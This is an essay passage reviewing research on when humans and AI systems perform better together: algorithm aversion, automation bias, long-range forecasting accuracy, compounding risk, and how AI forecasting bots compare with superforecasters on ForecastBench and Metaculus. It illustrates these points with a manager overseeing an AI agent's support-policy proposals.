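Adding a person to a model tends to help when the person performs better alone than the model does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

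| Person with AI compared with | Which results | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | Person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone | Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating something, such as text | +0.19 |

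The last figure could be due to chance, but the difference between tasks that involve choosing and tasks that involve creating was statistically significant. An overseer who approves or refuses an agent's proposal is choosing between fixed options, which is the less promising kind of task.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. When it was identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* supports this idea. Where models and people forecast about equally well, people who could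 tell when the model would help also tended to forecast more accurately.

The better-of-the-two standard is a little harsh, because whichever side scores higher in a single experiment has probably had some luck, and the pair has to beat that lucky score. But this wouldn't explain why the pairs did so much better when the person was ahead.

AI has become much better since 2023, so it now outperforms people on more tasks. The medical site epocrates reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset. The site adds that the models in this research are already largely outdated. A review of 52 clinical studies from 2025, described in the trade magazine Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone or whichever of the two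 was better alone.

In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary.

People and models can still complement each other when nobody has to decide which to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI systems gave more accurate results than either group alone, because they made different errors. The researchers pooled the answers afterwards, so no physician had to accept or reject an AI diagnosis. For the support policy, the equivalent would be to average the manager's and the forecaster's probabilities instead of asking the manager to accept or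 reject the forecast.

### Rejecting good advice

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject useful algorithms. *Medical Economics* reports that about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. People in their studies chose whether their pay would depend on the accuracy of a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and make some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

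This reaction is a serious problem for probability forecasts, because even a perfect forecaster will often seem wrong. If heavy losses follow exactly 70 percent of the policies that a forecaster rates at 70 percent, an overseer will still see three apparent mistakes in every ten forecasts, and may reject the next one for a bad reason. The overseer can tell a poor forecaster from a good one that gave 70 percent to a loss that didn't occur only by scoring many forecasts, for example with a Brier score.

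In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that physicians don't know what to do when an algorithm disagrees with them, even if the algorithm is right.

### Accepting bad advice

The opposite mistake, relying on automated advice despite evidence against it, is *automation bias*. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

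| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. The suggestions were wrong in nearly a third of cases, more than one would expect from a good product, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to bad advice than of the harm in a hospital.

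Other experiments give much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so on this threshold the advice did slightly more harm than good. The paper reports a 7 percent rate of automation bias, dividing those 38 cases by all 560 assessments. But pathologists could only give up a right answer for a wrong one when they had been right and the AI was wrong, which excludes many of the 560. By the same method, the dermatology experiment's rate would be about 2 percent, although physicians gave up a right answer in 35 percent of the cases where they could have made that mistake.

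Time pressure did not make pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

People may also accept advice because it protects them from blame. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer when they can point to a recommendation. A manager who approves a policy on a forecaster's advice can likewise point to that advice if customers leave.

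Some evidence from everyday practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial comparing doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so large-scale copying from the chatbot is unlikely. But the comparison doesn't show how the doctors would have handled a wrong suggestion.

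### Feedback, training and explanations

Seeing outcomes doesn't reliably correct either mistake. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, it made people trust a good model less. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found the opposite problem. They asked physicians to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into more and less sensitive groups. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for no one in the second. The physicians had the information they needed to see this but kept trusting the AI's groups, and in the second experiment they didn't notice that the treatment was useless.

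Explanations haven't helped much either. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that gave people the AI's explanation or its confidence and those that didn't. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. The dermatology study suggests that showing sources can reduce one mistake while increasing the other. If a forecaster links to three articles about customer loyalty, the overseer should check whether they are relevant to the new policy.

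Practice with a particular tool may be more useful. At the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied, the benefit of the hiring test seemed to grow over time, perhaps because managers learned how to use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from language models after training in using AI. Neither finding shows which of the two mistakes became rarer.

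Making corrections easier should help people resist wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. If rejecting an agent's proposal means writing a long justification while approving it takes one click, a company should expect too many approvals. (Fatigue from constant approvals is a separate problem.)

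Public pressure changed how often judges followed advice without making them better at choosing when to follow it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the formula's recommendation to jail high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Holding the support manager personally responsible for lost customers might similarly lead to more refusals without improving predictions.

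### Overseers who never learn the outcome

Researchers could evaluate overrides in bail and hiring because they had thousands of decisions and most of the results came within months. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably say how good any individual judge was. A manager who rules on a few policies a year will produce far less data.

For frequent actions, such as refunds, a company could copy the design of the bail study by assigning proposals at random to overseers who differ in strictness. Lenient overseers would then allow some actions that strict ones would have blocked, and the results would supply some of the missing data on outcomes. As with any trial of blocked actions, the company would need to be able to tolerate the damage.

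A company can also run some checks without waiting. It could see whether overseers block more low-risk actions in the week after a widely reported failure by some other agent, just as the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's crime. It could also mix old proposals with known results in with the new ones, attach wrong forecasts to some of them, and count how often overseers accept those forecasts. Catching the wrong forecasts would show that overseers don't accept every forecast the model makes, but it wouldn't show that they can foresee the effects of an untried policy.

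The bail and hiring studies are a good reason to follow a formula by default when it has a record on similar cases, as both of those formulas did. They don't show who is right if an AI forecaster gives the new support policy a 70 percent chance of heavy losses and the manager gives it 20. The forecaster's record on comparable questions would be better evidence. If the manager's lower figure rests on a specific fact, such as a promise from the largest reseller to stay, a colleague could check the same day whether the reseller made the promise and whether the forecaster's data included it.

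## How well people have forecast slow change

Few people have had their forecasts scored on outcomes that take years to appear. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Charles Dillon found only a limited public record of scored forecasts that looked more than about a year ahead. The best long-range evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has collected political forecasts since the 1980s.

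Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, dealt mostly with forecasts of one to five years. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and they had trouble beating base rates when they predicted changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. But they did better than random guessing, so the book does not show, as people often claim, that experts predict no better than a chimp throwing darts. Accuracy also fell the further ahead the forecasts were, at a rate that depended on the subject, the region and the period. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed this research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found the drop over the first five years smaller than popular accounts had suggested. The book is also often cited as proof that forecasts are worthless beyond five years, but it had almost no results that far out because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come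 due.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored two small sets of forecasts after the last of them came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 counted as experts on proliferation, and nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders. The researchers had no test of competence, so they identified experts by what people reported about their own work.

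The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Someone who thought a risk was 4 percent had to write zero, and 65 percent of all answers were zeros. The researchers had also picked subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have been too easy to forecast.

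The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" rows give the scores of an imaginary forecaster who knew what share of the cases would change and assigned every case that probability. Nobody could have known those shares in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Who forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
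| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. For the 25-year period, the experts gave higher average probabilities than the non-experts to countries that did go nuclear (72 percent versus 52) and lower ones to countries that didn't (9 percent versus 13), so they were not just giving higher probabilities across the board. When experts gave a probability above one half, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

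On borders, expertise made no detectable difference. The experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimate that error grew about 2.5 times faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons. They calculated this from yearly increases of 0.005 and 0.002, which are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. Some of the growth in error is unrelated to skill, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, and it is easier to get a good Brier score when almost nothing happens. Comparing each forecast with the base rate for the same period largely removes this problem. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third below the base rate's at five years but only about an eighth below it at 25, so most of their advantage had gone. The proliferation experts' error was still only half the base rate's at 25 years.

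However, the evidence for the proliferation experts' skill is weaker than the statistical tests suggest, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status. The statistical tests used 126 combinations of candidate country, starting year and period. The right answer was "yes" for only ten of them, and five of those ten were due to Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. The researchers did find that the experts' lead would have been slightly larger if Iran had also built a bomb before 2022.

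Experts may have forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well, but not border changes, because the engineering needed for a bomb follows from much better defined principles than the politics of secession. Tetlock and colleagues find this plausible, and it fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that the environment be regular. The researchers also suspect that the experts' forecasts could be reproduced from the answers to a few questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or rewards could make it stop. This would be close to Dawes's equal-weight formulas, in which choosing the right facts matters more than weighing them precisely. But the researchers didn't build such a formula, so nobody knows whether it would have matched the experts.

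The support policy partly resembles both subjects. The manager can trace how closed tickets lead to unrepaired faults and then to repeated complaints, and each step leaves records, as a weapons programme does. Whether those customers then leave may depend on a competitor's launch, so predicting that is more like guessing where a border will move.

On both subjects, the average of several people's forecasts beat most of the individual forecasts, with the largest gains at 25 years. For 5 and 10 years, a more complicated method did even better. It is based on the assumption that people disagree partly because they know different things, and is meant to combine what they know. At 25 years, the simple average did slightly better, perhaps because disagreements about such a distant future are mostly noise.

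Group forecasts still need checking on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### How small risks add up

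A forecaster who gives probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years has to work out how risk accumulates. If an event has a probability f of happening in one period, the chance that it doesn't happen is 1 − f. If the periods are independent and the risk stays the same, the chance that it doesn't happen in any of T periods is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. So the chance that it happens at least once is

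1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4 percent.

People often use shortcuts to estimate risk over many years. For a 1 percent yearly risk over 100 years, adding the yearly risks gives 100 percent, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1 percent, which is far too low. Another shortcut is to start with an estimate for a short period and barely raise it for longer ones. A forecaster might say 50 percent for five years, 60 for ten and 60 for 25, when a constant yearly risk would give 50, 75 and 97.

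Tetlock and colleagues took each person's five-year forecast and used a formula to calculate what the later ones should have been. The actual forecasts differed from the formula's results by eight percentage points on average, and from the results of simple addition by ten. The formula fit only slightly better, and the many forecasts of zero do little to distinguish the two methods because both turn a zero into another zero. Among people who started at 10 percent or higher, most raised their later forecasts too little. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

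The nuclear war forecasts from 1997 seem to show the same tendency. The table compares the average answers with what the formula gives from each group's ten-year figure.

| Period | Experts' forecast | Formula | Non-experts' forecast | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

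The experts' answers are close to a constant risk of about half a percent a year. The non-experts' ten-year figure implies a much higher yearly risk, but their 100-year forecast is almost the same as the experts', so it is lower than a constant risk at that yearly rate would give. Averaging explains part of this gap. The non-experts disagreed widely, and extrapolating from their average ten-year forecast gives a higher 100-year figure than extrapolating from each person's forecast and then averaging.

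These forecasts also show that a single event can reverse a good record on rare disasters. No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so the experts, who had given it a lower probability, scored better than the non-experts (0.01 against 0.06). If one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily when something they called nearly impossible happens.

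For an overseer, the repeated risk may build up over many actions in the same week rather than over decades. Suppose the support company's agent makes 1,000 small changes to customers' accounts in a year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm that stays hidden for months. An overseer who allows any change with less than a 1 percent chance of such harm will approve them all. The chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. To keep that chance below 10 percent, the risk from each change could be no more than about 1 in 9,500, and nobody can estimate a risk that small by reading a proposal.

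A coarse probability scale makes this worse. On the scale that Tetlock's forecasters used, a 4 percent risk rounds to zero. Twenty-five independent actions that each carry that risk have a 64 percent chance of causing harm at least once, but an overseer using that scale would record the risk of each action as zero.

If the benefit of each change outweighs its expected harm, the same is true of all 1,000 changes together, so the high total isn't automatically a reason to refuse. The total matters when the overseer has been treating 0.1 percent as zero, or when a single harm would ruin the company.

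The formula also assumes that the harms are independent, but an agent's mistakes often aren't. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1 percent chance that the agent has misunderstood something about every account, and otherwise all its changes are safe. The chance of any harm in the year is then 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent, but if there is any harm, it happens 1,000 times. The expected number of harms is one in both cases. An overseer who sees the agent repeatedly make the same kind of change should probably worry less about separate accidents and more about a single mistake that affects every change.

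### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. This section therefore relies on questionnaires filled in by 47 people, even though there are many old predictions about the year 2000.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise, but the data to check them had gone missing or had never existed. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two sources found for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

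Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50 percent sure, but badly if they claimed 90. The forecasts usually had no baseline, such as a continuation of the trend or a poll of educated people, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody seems to have planned to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. Even where one method clearly did better, the lack of random assignment made it hard to tell why.

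Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts about grants, and even Tetlock's carefully written questions were about quite different things, such as elections and defence spending. An overseer of AI agents likewise has to judge forecasts that are quite different from the ones that have been studied.

The support manager's narrow question about losing more than 11 percent of subscribers avoids most of these problems if the manager writes down a probability and the company keeps both its list of today's subscribers and its definition of cancelling. The company should also record a forecast based only on the base rate.

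### Predicting what an action will change

An accurate forecast of customer losses may still be a bad guide to the policy. Suppose the manager predicts that the new policy will raise yearly losses from 10 to 11 percent, and 11 percent of customers do leave. If a price rise would have driven away 11 percent under the old policy too, the new policy made no difference, and the manager was wrong about its effect, which is what mattered for the decision.

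In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, David Rhys Bernard distinguishes "state" forecasts, which predict what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, which predict the difference between taking an action and not taking it. Overseers need impact forecasts, but nearly all forecasting research, including Tetlock's, has dealt with state forecasts.

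To test long-run impact forecasts without a long wait, Bernard chose seven randomized trials that had started years earlier and would soon have results on effects 5 to 10 years after they began. Forecasters had results only from about the second year, so predicting a ten-year effect was like making an eight-year forecast, except that the answer would arrive within months.

In the finished study, which Bernard wrote with Philipp Schoenegger, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts. Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than members of the public. The experienced forecasters beat the academics on a score that took account of the whole range of effects each person thought possible, but there was no clear difference between their single best guesses. So the forecasters were better at judging how uncertain they should be, and no better at naming the most likely effect. All three groups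 were overconfident. (Bernard had hoped for 30 experienced forecasters and recruited fewer, partly because $50 an hour was too little for many of them.)

Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave some randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, more details of the programme or information about the place where it ran, but found no evidence that any of this improved accuracy. That is discouraging for a company that hopes to improve its overseers' long-run judgments with a training course and more background information.

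Studies of more ordinary experiments are somewhat more encouraging. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results in 100 projects, 66 of which had reported their findings. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. For instance, if people predict gains of 3, 6 and 9 points and the true gains are 1, 2 and 3, they greatly overestimate each gain but rank them correctly. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help.

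Averaging forecasts also made a large difference in *Predicting Experimental Results*, for which DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 experts to predict the effects of 15 treatments in one experiment. The average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts, and its correlation with the real effects was 0.77. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is what a manager needs when only choosing between two policies.

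Individual experts are not very good at predicting which of two policies will have the larger effect. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments. Only 65 percent of individual experts picked correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Telling forecasters that an idea has already failed may not improve their predictions either. In *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, researchers asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to predict the effects of a programme, and told a random selection of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic and hardly reacted to the news, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to it. If the support company first tries its policy on a few hundred customers, its managers would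 be wise to write down beforehand what result would change their minds.

It isn't obvious how the manager should correct for the tendency to overestimate effects. The rise in satisfaction may be smaller than the manager expects, but so may the loss of customers, and reducing both estimates could leave the decision unchanged.

Knowing a lot about causes doesn't necessarily help with state forecasts either. The UCLA Anderson Review reports on two tournaments in which social scientists made monthly predictions for a year. The scientists were no more accurate than the public and, on average, no better than simple methods such as historical averages.

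The same distinction between states and impacts applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists questions of the form "if this happens, how will it affect that?" among their remaining challenges.

### Predictions about AI itself

An overseer who gives an agent permanent permission to do something is implicitly forecasting AI progress. The company may well replace the agent's model within the year, and the new model will have the same permission and be able to do more with it. People have a poor record of predicting how much more a new model will be able to do.

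In 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The table gives the average probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

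| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The forecasters expected too much progress on climate technology, so they weren't simply biased against new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

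Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. But individuals didn't beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

People who did well on the short-range questions had much the same views about long-term risks as people who did badly. The short-range record therefore couldn't settle the disagreement about those risks, though it may still be useful, because nobody knows yet which long-term views are right. Similarly, Tetlock's proliferation experts had the better record over 25 years, but their forecasts of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's.

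Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems.

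AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd explains that he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low on several measures.

Some people erred in the other direction. Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. The size and direction of the error depend on who made the forecast, so adding a fixed correction to every forecast of AI progress would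 be a mistake.

Forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do but were better at predicting their wider consequences. Most expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.

Knowing how capable AI will become doesn't settle what it will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts about both in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they had different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. Two managers could likewise agree on what next year's agent will be able to do and still disagree about whether the support policy will drive customers away.

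## How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

The two managers could ask an AI forecaster about their disagreement and get a probability within minutes. The best of these systems now do about as well as top human forecasters on questions about public events that resolve within a few months. It is much less clear how well they would do on a question about a company's private policy that takes twelve months to resolve.

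### What an AI forecaster does

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a *scaffold*, a program that takes the model through a long research process, gives it search tools and lets it start helper agents to work on parts of the question.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system made by FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three helpers and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7 percent and listed 212 sources. Its reasons included the 200 or more viruses that cause colds, the slow timetable of a new project to end colds, and people's reluctance to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. Its answer also included the caveat that the US doesn't track colds well enough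 to confirm such a fall.

Another company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three forecasters may have relied on the same articles. Nobody can score the forecasts until 2040, and even then one question will barely distinguish the forecasters. For example, if colds don't fall by half, the two systems' Brier scores will be 0.005 and 0.008.

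The forecasting website Metaculus runs dozens of simpler bots. Each one searches the news, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, gets five forecasts from a language model and combines them. The prompt, which is included in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This reminder suits most news questions, but an agent's proposal is itself a change, so a manager using the prompt would need to make clear that the old policy is ending.

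More elaborate systems divide up the work. The system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result for known biases and keep it within a minimum and a maximum. The limits protect a bot from a terrible score when an event it rated nearly impossible happens. But they could be a problem for an overseer, because a forecaster that never goes below 1 percent gives the same forecast for a risk of 1 in 200 as for one of 1 in 10,000.

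### How tournaments keep the answers from leaking

Testing a forecaster on past events is quick, but a language model may have read about the outcome during training, or a search may turn up a page written after the event. Tournaments avoid both problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, does the same, and the research group Epoch AI says this leaves no risk of contamination from training data.

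Bots could also copy people, so Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. In the spring 2026 season, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last hour and a half.

The drawback of a live test is that researchers must wait for its questions to resolve. If they ask a five-year question today, the answer will come long after newer models have replaced the one they tested. David Rhys Bernard tested people by asking about old randomized trials that had new results coming soon. His method should work for AI forecasters too, because a model can't have read unpublished results.

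### Probable parity on ForecastBench

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI models on ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, called the gap modest and reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model they tested. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

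ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program writes "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices or economic statistics. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

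On the overall ranking, the statistical test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour would appear about 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small real difference.

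The human baseline is also weak because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. The institute compares them using a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, makes this objection in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the people in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams have outperformed individuals in randomized experiments. Using the median of their forecasts recovers some of the benefit of a group, but not what people learn by arguing with each other.

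The firm's objection about copying matters more for overseers. In earlier ForecastBench tests, GPT-4.5 received the current market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system that mostly repeats a good market's price will score well, but there will be no price to repeat when a manager asks about the support policy. How much the newest systems depend on market prices is an open question.

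Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations cited market prices as a main source. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they held their forecast of a rate cut at 100 percent while the market's was in the low 90s. This shows some independence from the market, but their Brier score for that decision was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

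### The Metaculus seasons

Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals, whom it selects for their records on the site, with a team of the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions the professionals don't answer, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean for an outcome that the professionals had rated 80 percent likely.

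| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

In the spring season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of these: 63 yes-or-no, 27 numerical and nine multiple-choice. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the 99, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. The bots were ahead on the numerical questions and behind on the other two kinds, though these groups are too small to show much.

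*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than that. But the p-value is not the probability that the teams are equal. A range calculated from it suggests that the true gap could plausibly be about six points in either direction. Where the professionals gave 80 percent, the bots might typically give anything from 75 to 85 percent.

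A team of all 274 bots did much worse in the summer, with a score of −12.08. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but adding more bots made the team worse. Averaging helps less when many of the forecasters are weak or make the same mistakes. Nine of the ten best-placed bot makers who answered a survey in the spring used the same model, GPT-5.4, in their final forecasts. If a company asks five forecasters built on the same model, their answers may be closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

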